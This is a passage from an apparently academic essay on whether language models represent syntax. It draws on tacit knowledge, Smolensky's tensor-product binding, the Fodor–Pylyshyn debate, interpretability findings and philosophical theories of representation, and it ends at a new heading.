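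Devitt could also accept that listeners store something, but say that it is an unfinished thought. On hearing "Janet knows the student", they might form the thought that Janet is acquainted with a student. This would be a mistake about what Janet knows, not about grammar. The pronoun sentences are harder to explain this way. Both describe a file that someone copied and that disappeared, and nothing about files makes one reading less plausible than the other. A listener who rules out one reading must be using the structure of the sentence, or a thought with nearly the same structure.

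### Structures that are not about anything

Rey thinks the mind contains representations of noun phrases but no noun phrases. The linguist David Adger thinks it contains the noun phrases themselves and that speakers need no states about them. He says that when generative linguists talk about "linguistic representations", they just mean linguistic structures. In his view, a noun phrase is a configuration of a speaker's brain, described abstractly, as a water molecule is a configuration of atoms. The atoms aren't about water, and a noun phrase in the brain isn't about a noun phrase. A tree on a linguist's page, however, represents the structure in the speaker's brain.

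Adger proposes that sounds reach these structures through transduction, the conversion of a physical event into one that a computation can use. A thermometer in a heating system, for example, converts warmth into an electrical signal. Adger cites a study of premature babies by Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues (2013) as evidence that people are born with such a mechanism for speech. Language areas of the babies' brains responded strongly to the difference between "b" and "g", but not to the difference between male and female voices, although the second difference is acoustically much larger. Rats showed the opposite pattern.

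Once the sounds are in a usable form, they activate words in the listener's memory. Each word has grammatical features, such as being a noun, and the listener's grammar combines the words into larger structures. English speakers reject "Which woman did you wonder when left?" because their grammar cannot build an acceptable structure from the words in that order. They don't need any internal state that represents the sentence or the rule it breaks.

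Rey accepts that transduction has a role, but argues that it can deliver only speech sounds, while children have to hear those sounds *as* words and phrases. Adger replies that nothing needs to detect nouns in the sound, because being a noun is a feature of the stored word that the sound activates.

Rey and Pereplyotchik also differ from Adger over what a mistake is. A reader of "The old man the boats" usually takes "man" to be a noun and then gets stuck, because here it is a verb meaning "to crew". For Rey or Pereplyotchik, the reader has misrepresented the word. Adger can say that the reader picked the stored noun "man" and that the grammar could not build a complete sentence with it, without treating that choice as false.

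Other mistakes don't leave the listener stuck. "Visiting professors can be boring" can be about professors who visit or about going to see professors. If the speaker means one and the listener understands the other, the listener has misunderstood, even though the listener's grammar has built a well-formed structure. Adger could say that the two people's structures don't match, without calling either structure false. If a misunderstanding of syntax is only a mismatch of this kind, Adger doesn't need states about syntax. If it is something more, Rey has identified something that Adger's account leaves out.

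Adger writes only about people, but the view extends easily to language models. A pattern of activation that occurs with "keys", "dogs" and "toys" might be the model's plural feature and take part in its processing without being about plurality. The model would then have syntactic structure but no content about syntax.

### Tacit knowledge: 20 states or 100

Devitt's minimal claim covers too many different systems, since it is true of anything that gives the right outputs. The Representational Thesis excludes any system that doesn't represent the rules. The philosopher Gareth Evans described an intermediate position in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981).

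Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "Ann sings" or "Bob sleeps", so there are 100 sentences. One speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, one for understanding each sentence. Another might have 20 states, one for each name and each predicate, and a way of combining them. The state for "Ann" would help explain how this speaker understands all ten sentences about Ann.

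Both speakers understand every sentence, so an ordinary test of comprehension can't tell them apart. But they would differ if something damaged one of their states, or if they learned a new word:

| Change | Speaker with 100 dispositions | Speaker with 20 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to one state | Loses one sentence | Loses the ten sentences that contain one word |
| Damage to two states | Loses two sentences | Loses 20 sentences if both states are for names, or 19 if one is for a name and one for a predicate |
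| An eleventh name | Needs ten new dispositions | Needs one new state |

Losing both the name "Ann" and the predicate "sings" removes 19 sentences rather than 20, because "Ann sings" is among the ten sentences lost with each.

Evans counted the speaker with 20 states as having tacit knowledge of what each word contributes to a sentence. Martin Davies later developed this into a general account, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single state is a common cause of all the performances the rule covers. Evans's example is about meaning, but one can apply the same test to agreement by asking whether a single state explains why a speaker uses plural verbs after "keys", "dogs" and every other plural subject.

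Evans did not think these states were beliefs. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use this belief for many purposes, such as avoiding the mushroom, warning a friend or poisoning an enemy. The state for "Ann" only helps the speaker understand sentences that contain "Ann".

A mechanism can also be the common cause of many outputs without representing a rule. If a calculator has a single mechanism for carrying, one broken part would spoil every sum that involves a carry. By the common-cause test, the calculator has tacit knowledge of the rule for carrying, but tacit knowledge in this sense is a way of embodying a rule, and nothing in the calculator states it.

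### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as Davies defined it. Budding contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge and mere conformity. An older question-answering program might have explicit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, because it stores a statement of that fact and retrieves it when someone asks. Conformity requires only the right outputs. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats and to the rule that animals with slit pupils are cats. If all the cats in the pictures have both features, we can't tell from the network's answers which rule describes its workings. Someone who says that the network tacitly knows one rule rather than the other is making a claim about what causes those answers.

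Davies set three constraints, which Budding calls semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Roughly, they require that the system's inputs and outputs can be described in terms of what they mean, that inputs covered by the same rule share a feature the system's mechanism can respond to, and that the same mechanism produces all the outputs the rule covers. Davies denied that complex neural networks satisfy these constraints. Budding thinks that current language models can, and that some already do.

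Budding is mainly interested in facts, and one of the examples is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022). They found a part of a model responsible for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This one edit changed several different sentences, as one would expect if they had a common cause. If the model had 100 separate dispositions instead, an edit to one sentence would have left the others unchanged.

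Budding uses grammar to illustrate two senses of "tacit". Suppose a network has learned subject–verb agreement and researchers locate the rule inside it. The network's knowledge would be tacit in one sense, because finding it requires special tools and a lot of interpretation. But it would be explicit in another sense, because the rule can be stated in words. Knowledge would be tacit in this second sense only if it guided the network's behaviour and nobody could, even in principle, describe what it means.

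Budding describes tacit knowledge as a matter of "implicitly represented rules", which suggests that a model with tacit knowledge of agreement represents the agreement rule. The calculator is a reason to doubt this. An engineer can say exactly which rule its carrying mechanism follows, but the mechanism isn't about that rule. If researchers found a single mechanism for agreement in a language model, they would have shown that the model does more than conform to the rule, but not that it represents the rule.

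Davies's constraints are more favourable to the idea that a model represents particular sentences. They require inputs that fall under the same rule to share a feature that the mechanism responds to. For agreement, this might be something that the activations for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the tree" share and those for "The key to the cabinets" lack. Such a feature would be a good candidate for a representation of a plural subject, just as the position of a wheel represents 7. Tacit knowledge is therefore an alternative to representing the rule, but it is compatible with representing the syntax of each sentence and may even depend on it. This doesn't prove that the feature is a representation, since Adger could accept that the feature exists and deny that it is about anything.

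### What the positions predict about agreement

Suppose that a network always chooses correctly between "is" and "are" in an experimenter's test sentences. All the positions are compatible with this result, but they lead to different expectations about what is inside the network:

| Claim about the network | What it contains | What an experimenter should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It only conforms to the agreement rule | Perhaps a separate habit for each noun and verb | Damage can spoil agreement for "keys" and leave "dogs" unaffected |
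| It embodies the rule | One mechanism for agreement in general | Damage to the mechanism spoils agreement for many nouns and verbs at once |
| It represents the syntax of the sentence | A state that marks "keys" as a plural subject | Changing the state to singular makes the network choose "is" |
| It represents the rule | A statement of the rule, which the network's processing uses | Changing the statement changes agreement in every sentence |

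The second and third claims can both be true, as they are of the calculator with its gears and wheels. If the third is true and the network sometimes chooses "are" after "The key to the cabinets", at least some of these errors should occur because the state wrongly marked the subject as plural. One might also expect a state that is about the subject to affect more than the verb, for example whether the network later uses "it" or "they". Devitt's brute-causal proposal gives no reason to expect one state to have several uses, since each clue can directly cause its own response.

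The fourth claim is harder to test, because damage to an embodied rule could also affect every sentence. It would help to find a state that the network uses both to choose verbs and to answer questions about grammar. Chatbots can recite the agreement rule when asked, but this doesn't show that they use it when they write. A native English speaker can also recite the rule after reading it in a book, long after learning to follow it. To show that a chatbot uses its statement of the rule when it writes, an experimenter would have to change whatever produces the statement and see whether the verbs change too.

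No experiment of this kind would decide between Rey's view and Adger's. Both would expect the model to have a state that differs between singular and plural subjects, and the verb to change when an experimenter changes that state. Rey would say that the state is about the subject's number, while Adger would say that it is part of a structure and isn't about anything. Choosing between them requires an account of what makes an internal state about something.

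## How vectors can carry the structure of a sentence

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different chases. A linguist's trees for the two sentences show the difference by putting "dog" in the subject's place in one and "cat" in the other. A language model has only vectors, which are lists of numbers in which nobody has marked a place for the subject. Each number is a part of the vector, but it is less obvious how a vector could have parts that correspond to the words and phrases of a sentence.

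Philosophers and psychologists argued about this in the late 1980s. They called the study of neural networks as models of the mind "connectionism".

### Symbols that contain other symbols

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine two machines that can infer "A" from "A and B". The first machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The second is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" causes activity in another node labelled "A". The expression "A and B" on the tape contains "A" as a part, but the node labelled "A and B" does not contain the node labelled "A". Only the node's label has parts, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

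Fodor and Pylyshyn call systems like the tape machine classical, and they set two conditions for a classical system. First, it builds complex representations out of parts that are themselves representations, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Second, its processes respond to this structure. The tape machine's rule, for example, works on "A and B" and also on "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", from which it derives "A or B or C". They mean both conditions literally. If the brain is classical, some physical relation in it must correspond to one symbol being part of another, and that relation must help cause what the brain does.

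A network does not meet the first condition just by spreading a representation over many units, because the individual units may not represent anything. Analysing a concept into features does not meet the condition either. A network might represent a cup partly by the feature "has a handle", but that feature is not part of the concept of a cup in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

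Fodor and Pylyshyn care about constituents because human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have related ones. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain in a classical system, since both sentences use the same parts and the same rules for combining them. A network with one node per sentence could have a node for the first and none for the second.

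This leads to a dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a neural network. If the network has no structured symbols, we can't use it to explain why thought is systematic. If it does have them, Fodor and Pylyshyn say, it merely implements a classical system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. Studying the network would then teach us about the brain's hardware but nothing new about thinking.

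### Binding words to roles

The simplest way to put two words into one vector is to add their vectors. If "dog" is (1, 2) and "cat" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) for both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", so the sum alone can't distinguish the two sentences.

One remedy is to have separate features for separate roles, such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that this fails for longer sentences, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but a system would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences in the language.

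In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) offered a different remedy, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Roles have vectors as well as words, and the network binds a word to a role by taking the tensor product of their vectors. This is a table of the products of each number in the first vector with each number in the second, so vectors of *n* and *m* numbers give a table of *n* × *m* numbers.

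Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). To bind "dog" to the subject role, multiply each number in (1, 2) by each number in (1, 0). This gives a first row of 1 and 0 and a second row of 2 and 0. Binding "cat" to the object role works the same way, and adding the two tables gives a single table for the sentence:

```
dog as subject     cat as object      "dog chased cat"

   1   0              0   3               1   3
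   2   0       +      0   1       =       2   1

cat as subject     dog as object      "cat chased dog"

   3   0              0   1               3   1
   1   0       +      0   2       =       1   2
```

The two sentences now have different tables. We can find the subject by multiplying the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the subject role and adding the products. In the first table, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "dog". The same calculation on the second table gives (3, 1), the vector for "cat".

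These tables leave out the verb because role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles. Suppose "chased" is (2, 2) and the verb role is (1, 1). Adding their product to the first table makes the top row 3 and 5 and the bottom row 4 and 3. Reading out the subject now gives (3, 4), a mixture of "dog" and "chased". Role vectors with three numbers would solve this. Smolensky shows that a network can recover every part of a structure exactly as long as the structure fits within the network's capacity. Beyond that capacity, accuracy declines gradually.

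The method also handles clauses inside clauses, because a system can bind the result of one binding to a further role. For example, it could bind "dog" to the subject role and then bind the result to a role for the first clause. This keeps words in different clauses distinct without requiring a new basic feature for each sentence. The drawback is that each further binding multiplies the number of entries in the vector.

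### Whether the parts do any work

In the tables above, the subject is easy to find because it is simply the first column. The columns work like labelled slots, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that each table contains its words as a written sentence does. Smolensky was more interested in representations without slots, in which every number can contribute to every word. The same words with different role vectors show how this works. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the tables become:

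```
"dog chased cat"      "cat chased dog"

    4   −2                4    2
    3    1                3   −1
```

Neither "dog" nor "cat" is a column of either table any more. The bottom row of the first table matches the vector for "cat" only by coincidence. The first column is (4, 3) in both tables, the sum of the two words, and the second column is the subject minus the object. Adding the two numbers in each row and halving the result still gives the subject. For "dog chased cat", this gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is the vector for "dog".

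Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that words recovered in this way are not really parts of the table. In *Language of Thought* (1997), Aydede quotes their requirement that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". So an instance of "dog" must be present whenever "dog chased cat" is. They accused Smolensky of mistaking a representation of constituent structure for the structure itself. On their view, the table could at most represent a sentence's structure, as the number 417 can represent a tree.

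According to Aydede, their deeper worry was that if "dog" is not present in the table, it can't cause anything, so no process can respond to it. A network could respond to "dog" only after calculating it from the table.

Smolensky doesn't think a network has to take a structure apart before using it. In his 1990 paper, he rejects the idea of a network that applies symbolic rules to a tree one after another. He thinks the network should instead process all the numbers in the representation at once, and that the symbols are a useful description of the information in them. Aydede reports that Smolensky and others see no reason in principle why a process couldn't respond to structure in this way.

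The tables with mixed columns show that it is at least possible for a network to use a sentence's structure without extracting its words. A neuron that adds half of each number in the top row gives 1 for "dog chased cat" and 3 for "cat chased dog", so its output depends on which word is the subject, although the subject's vector never appears. A network can also exchange the subject and the object by changing the sign of both numbers in the second column. This turns the first table into the second, and the same change would work for any other pair of words. Like the tape machine's rule, it is a general operation on structure, but it never extracts a word.

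Fodor and McLaughlin could correctly answer that the causes here are four numbers, none of which is a word. But this doesn't show that the process is insensitive to structure, since the process gives the right result for every pair of words. Aydede notes that they support their claim mainly by asking how else a process could be sensitive to structure, and the change of sign is one answer.

A better objection is that a network *could* process tensor products systematically but doesn't have to. Someone could wire it to exchange "dog" and "cat" correctly but get every other pair wrong. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, argues that networks without literal constituents do not provide an adequate framework for explaining why related abilities go together. Smolensky's reply to Fodor and McLaughlin ran to 67 pages, and McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*,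 had room to answer only part of it.

### Two ways of being built from parts

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, had already given names to the two kinds of structure in this dispute. A system of representation is *concatenative* if every complex expression contains instances of its constituents, as "(P and Q)" contains a "P". It is *functionally compositional* if there are general and reliable procedures for building complex expressions from their constituents and for getting the constituents back. Concatenation is one way of meeting the second requirement, but there are others.

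van Gelder's example comes from logic. Kurt Gödel devised a way of coding formulas as numbers. Suppose the code for "not" is 3 and the code for "P" is 5. The code for "not P" is then 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. Anyone can recover the constituents by dividing 1944 by 2 and by 3 as often as possible, which takes three divisions by 2 and five by 3. But the numeral "1944" contains neither a "3" nor a "5". van Gelder remarks that every 5 has a flat top and that nothing in 1944 does.

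The code number 417 is different, because no procedure can recover the parts of its tree from it without the linguist's list. It represents a structure without being compositional in either sense. The mixed tables are like 1944, because one procedure works for every sentence. Van Gelder's slogan for the connectionist position is "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

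van Gelder takes this to mean that networks can escape the dilemma. They can have compositional representations without being classical, because classical theorists are committed to concatenation. Aydede disagrees. The hypothesis that people think in a language of thought requires representations with a combinatorial structure and processes that respond to it, and Aydede argues that it doesn't matter how a brain or a network physically achieves this. If Smolensky's networks really met both requirements, they would be a new and interesting kind of language of thought.

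For language models, this is largely a disagreement about what to call "classical". Van Gelder and Aydede agree that a vector can be functionally compositional without containing its constituents side by side. So a researcher who finds no segment of an activation that means "dog" has learned little about whether the activation has a structure.

### What researchers have found in trained networks

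Smolensky designed tensor products by hand. McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, asks whether networks learn something similar through training alone. McCoy studied networks in which an encoder turns a series of digits, such as 3, 6, 7, into a single vector, and a decoder turns that vector into words, either in the same order ("three six seven") or reversed. Both tasks require the vector to preserve the digits and their order.

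McCoy then trained a separate tensor-product system to imitate the encoder. The system learns a vector for every digit and every position, binds each digit to its position, adds up the results and converts the sum to the encoder's format. It can count positions from the left, from the right or from both ends. McCoy fed the system's output to the original decoder, which had not been trained on it. McCoy reports a very strong approximation for both recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and transformers, so the decoder could use the imitation in place of the encoder's own vector.

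This is good evidence that training can produce functionally compositional vectors that nobody designed. But a row of digits has no phrases, and "third from the left" is a much simpler role than "subject". McCoy describes the results for networks trained on natural language as no more than promising.

Other researchers have looked for variable binding, the ability to attach a value to a placeholder and retrieve it later. In a computer program, for example, "x = 5" followed by "y = x" gives y the value 5, and the same method has to work for any letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that Wu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an artificial dataset and found that the models learned to bind variables systematically. The models developed specialised circuits that use their vectors as addressable memory, storing a value at one location and fetching it when needed. Tang and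 colleagues (2025) worked out the algorithm that a transformer had learned for another artificial task. Some attention heads passed on information about positions, and others retrieved the items that a function applied to. Researchers have also found that actual language models have a mechanism for binding entities to their attributes.

Behavioural tests give a more mixed picture of how systematic such models are. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, such as using a noun as an object after seeing it only as a subject in training. In experiments by Yao and Koller (2022), transformers failed almost completely when the structure was new, such as when prepositional phrases were nested more deeply than in training. Later researchers traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test's notation,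 and removing those features improved the transformers' performance a good deal. A transformer that Lake and Baroni (2023) trained on many small invented languages matched human accuracy on new instructions, but critics found that it still failed on trivial variations.

In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Millière calls Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma a false dichotomy. In his view, transformers compute over representations with constituents, but they combine vectors through a "fuzzy" kind of variable binding instead of joining discrete symbols. The circuits that Wu and colleagues found support the claim about constituents for models trained on an artificial task. These circuits also weaken the assumption that a trained network must either be unstructured or copy a classical computer, although a defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call an addressable memory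 a classical device.

### Relations between vectors

Smolensky's tables put a whole sentence into one vector, but a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so its internal state literally has parts. After "The keys to the cabinet", it has one vector at the position of "keys" and another at "cabinet". The model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", so that vector still has to combine information from several words.

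Because each token has its own vector, structure can also lie in the relations between vectors. An attention head computes two further vectors for each token, a query and a key. To calculate how much weight one token gives to another, it multiplies the numbers in the first token's query by the matching numbers in the second token's key and adds the results. Suppose the query at "cabinet" is (2, 0), the key at "keys" is (3, 1) and the key at "cabinet" is (0, 2). The score for "keys" is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the score for "cabinet" is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. At "cabinet", the head therefore takes nearly all its information from "keys".

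Mallory argues that this makes attention unusually powerful, because it lets the model use information that is only implicit in how two vectors are related. For example, the dot product of (2, 0) and (3, 1) is 6, a number that appears in neither vector. A recurrent network compresses what it has read into one vector and has no operation that compares the vectors of different words. The network that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural was recurrent, so a network can do well on subject-verb agreement without such comparisons.

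Attention also differs from the links in the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. They wrote that such a link can mean only that one node sends activation to another. In a transformer, how much information one token passes to another depends on the vectors of both, so the same head can connect a verb to a subject two words back in one sentence and ten words back in another.

Mallory concludes that a single language model contains several formats. Some ways of numbering tokens are purely nominal, meaning that the relations among the numbers don't correspond to any relations among the words. Other information lies in directions, so that moving a vector one way might change a word from singular to plural, or in the relations that attention heads compute. In Mallory's view, relations between vectors represent relations between things only if some operation in the model uses them. A match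 between a syntax tree and the distances between vectors, such as the one Manning and colleagues found in BERT, is therefore not enough.

### Sharp and blurred states

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, also holds that one model can work in several ways, but focuses on how close its states are to all-or-nothing. Grammatical distinctions are often yes-or-no; for example, English verbs have a past tense and prepositions don't. Word meaning is vaguer, and there is no exact rule for when to use "swift" instead of "fast". Boleda argues that neural networks suit language because they can handle both kinds of distinction. Some of their functions change gradually for moderate inputs but act almost like a switch for large ones.

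Boleda calls a network's behaviour near-symbolic when the network has small components that are "causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct". In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, one neuron responds to verbs in the simple past. When Bau and colleagues (2019) changed the value of one neuron in an older translation system, the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" switched from feminine to masculine throughout. One attention head in BERT connects possessives to their nouns, such as "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Wash., plant".

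Such components are rarely as clear-cut as symbols. In the smallest version of GPT-2, about 90% of the attention heads that Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined respond to several unrelated properties. When researchers disable a head, other heads may perform its function. Boleda admits that the definition of "near-symbolic" is fuzzy, and does not expect language models to be complete symbolic systems.

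However, a state can be sharp without having parts. A neuron that responds only to past-tense verbs is like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A and B", which is either active or inactive and has no parts. By contrast, the mixed tables preserve who chased whom, even though every number in them depends on both words. Most of Boleda's examples therefore show that models can treat grammatical categories almost discretely, but not that their representations have constituents.

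Circuits come closer to showing structure. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 uses a group of attention heads to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and produce the other, "Mary". The procedure applies to names in general, as a symbolic rule would. But as described, it depends on which name is repeated, and a model could follow it without representing "John" as the subject of "gave".

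The vectors in a trained network can thus be functionally compositional, and transformers add relations between vectors that their attention heads can use. The evidence is strongest for digits and artificial tasks and weaker for the syntax of ordinary sentences. It also concerns only the vehicles. Fodor and Pylyshyn count something as a constituent only if it is itself a representation, and we can't tell from the arithmetic of binding whether a vector is one, or what it would represent. In the table for "dog chased cat", the numbers would be the same whether the vector (1, 0) stood for the grammatical subject or for the animal that does the chasing. These roles are separate in "The cat was chased by the dog", where "the cat" is the subject but the dog does the chasing.

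## What makes an internal state represent something

Suppose that one number in a language model's activations is high after "The keys to the cabinet" and low after "The key to the cabinet", and that the model switches between "are" and "is" when researchers raise or lower it. The number might represent that the subject is plural. Or it might only cause the plural verb, just as pressing a button makes a doorbell ring without representing bells. Philosophers have several theories of what makes the difference. They developed most of them for animals, whose brain states also have no labels showing what they represent.

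### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to show the problem with this theory. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's brain, and occasionally bees do too. On this theory, the state represents "fly or bee" rather than "fly", so a frog that responds to a bee has made no mistake. Neither has a frog that responds to a falling seed, because the state then represents seeds as well. The theory therefore doesn't allow the state to be wrong in the way a road sign can be.

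Measuring the correlation precisely doesn't solve the problem. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain we are about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half of all subjects are singular and half are plural, a subject's number has an entropy of one bit. A state that always matches the subject's number removes all the uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the number. A state that matches nine times out of ten, whether the subject is singular or plural, carries about 0.53 bits.

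Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the subject's number carries as much information about the state as the state carries about the subject's number. One state can also carry information about many things. The state in the example would carry information about the subject, the verb that comes next, and whether the text has an "s" after "key". The formula doesn't determine which of these the state means.

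*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Fred Dretske's stricter definition. Under it, a state carries the information that a subject is plural only if the probability of a plural subject, given the state and some background conditions, is 1. Such information can't be false, so this definition doesn't explain how a state can misrepresent something either.

### Information, use and error

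Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three testable criteria for when a language model's internal state represents a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the model's later processing must depend on that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. The first two criteria closely match what Millière and Buckner call the information condition and the use condition.

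Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the use condition with a model that, given "I ate these", assigns a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" as the next word. If an experimenter changes the state for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" then becomes more probable than "apples", the model was using that state.

The system also has to use the state in a way that fits the state's content. Yetman points out that someone can soak up spilled milk with a map of Toronto without using its information about the streets. Similarly, replacing a whole activation with random values would probably spoil the model's choice of verb, along with much else. That would show that the model depends on the activation, but not that it depends on the activation's information about grammatical number.

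A state can meet both conditions, carrying information and being used by the system, and still have no standard of correctness. The frog's state carries information about flies, and the frog uses it to catch them. But the state also carries information about the presence of either a fly or a bee, and the frog uses it to snap at both. The two conditions therefore don't settle whether snapping at a bee is an error. Millière and Buckner conclude that meeting them is not enough to make a state a representation, which can be wrong, rather than just a step in a causal chain.

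Yetman leaves misrepresentation off the list of conditions for representation. Harding includes it because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. Yetman replies that whether they do depends on how the system uses them. For example, someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost. This is a good reason not to define representations by the success they bring. But calling the map accurate even when its user is lost requires a standard of correctness, which Yetman's conditions don't supply.

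### How a history can set a standard

One popular way to explain how an internal state can be wrong is to appeal to its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. A heart is therefore defective if it doesn't pump, but not if it is silent. Similarly, an animal's brain state may have the function of occurring when there is a fly, because ancestors with such a state caught more flies and left more offspring. If a bee causes the state, it has occurred in the wrong circumstances. Millière and Buckner note that an error can also happen later, if the system uses the state in a way that doesn't suit its content.

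Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, says that functions can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or contributing to an organism's own survival. Each of these can stabilise a behaviour because of what the behaviour achieves, and those achievements then count as success.

Training a language model is a kind of learning from feedback. A state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural helps the model predict verbs, so training tends to preserve and strengthen whatever produces that state. Millière and Buckner therefore think next-word prediction puts strong pressure on a model's states to track the syntactic roles of words. On this theory, a state could have the function of tracking plural subjects even though no engineer planned it.

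A history of selection does not always settle what a state represents. Williams argues that frogs snap at little black flying things because such things have usually been flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches something else has failed. Karen Neander, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, holds that toads' states represent small, dark, moving objects because the states respond to those objects. On her view, a toad that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has seen it correctly and is just unlucky. The two views start from much the same evolutionary story but differ over whether what a state represents depends on what it detects or on why detecting it was useful.

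### Structures that match

Other theories start from maps. A map represents many places at once, and the relations among its dots match the relations among the places. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives Shea's definition of such a match. Take some vehicles with a relation V among them, and some things with a relation H among them. A function *f* that maps the vehicles onto the things is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles,

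V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a map with north at the top, the vehicles are dots, the things are cities, V is "left of" and H is "west of". The Paris dot is left of the Berlin dot, and Paris is west of Berlin. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations a homomorphism. Unlike an isomorphism, it need not be one-to-one, so two dots may stand for the same city.

Such mappings are easy to find. Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* pairs 0 °C with a height of 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm. The heights go up and then down, so this would be a useless thermometer. But we can invent a relation, "precedes", that holds only between 12 cm and 44 cm and between 44 cm and 5 cm, and it matches "one degree colder than" perfectly. We can do the same for syntax by assigning three lists of random numbers to "the", "keys" and "fell", and stipulating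 that the first list is "linked" to the second and the second to the third. The lists then correspond to the dependency tree of "The keys fell".

Maley rules out such cases by allowing only natural relations of magnitude, such as "taller than". Shea instead requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this requirement into two parts. Processing must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one outside the system.

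If a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, and their shades happened to match some relation among nearby objects, the colours would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Similarly, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its own patterns, but the patterns don't represent the asteroids, because the asteroids don't affect whether the frog gets fed.

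Rats provide a more promising case. Each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain activates sequences of these cells in advance to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat's success depends on whether the links between cells match the distances between places.

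Williams also warns that one correspondence may be a by-product of another. Words that are close together in a syntax tree are often close together in the sentence too, so distances between a model's activations may match the tree only because they match the word order, which the model uses. To show that the model also uses the match with the tree, researchers would need sentences in which words close together in the tree are further apart in the sentence, such as "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are here".

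### Analogue and structural representation

Maley argues that structural representation is just what people usually call analogue representation. In a liquid thermometer, one magnitude, the height of the liquid, rises and falls with another, the temperature. A digital thermometer only changes from one pattern of digits to another, and "15" is not a larger pattern than "14". A black-and-white photograph is a more complicated case of the analogue principle. Its shades of grey vary with the amount of light in the scene, and the positions of its points match positions there. For Maley, maps and thermometers differ in how many dimensions they have.

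In a reply, Mallory accepts Maley's preference for homomorphisms over isomorphisms but still distinguishes analogue from structural representation. An analogue system has an advantage even if nothing compares its states, because a small disturbance in a vehicle causes only a small error in content. For structural representation, Mallory requires that computations use the relations between vehicles, however many dimensions those vehicles have.

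Suppose a number in a model's activations rises steadily with a word's depth in the syntax tree. If the number represents depth at all, Maley would call it both analogue and structural. Mallory would also call it analogue, but would call it structural only if a later step, perhaps in an attention head, compared the depths of two words. The disagreement is partly about terms, since Maley deliberately separates representations from the computations that use them and doesn't try to say what makes something a representation. Both accept that the number doesn't represent depth just because it matches depth.

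Neither view helps much with grammatical number, which in English has only two values. Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that we can treat as on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off when there isn't. We can easily find a relation between "on" and "off" that corresponds to a relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise, but the cricket never uses that relation. It only uses each state to decide whether to flee. A state that is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones is like the cricket's cell. It may be a representation, but not because of a structural correspondence.

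### Representations as explanations

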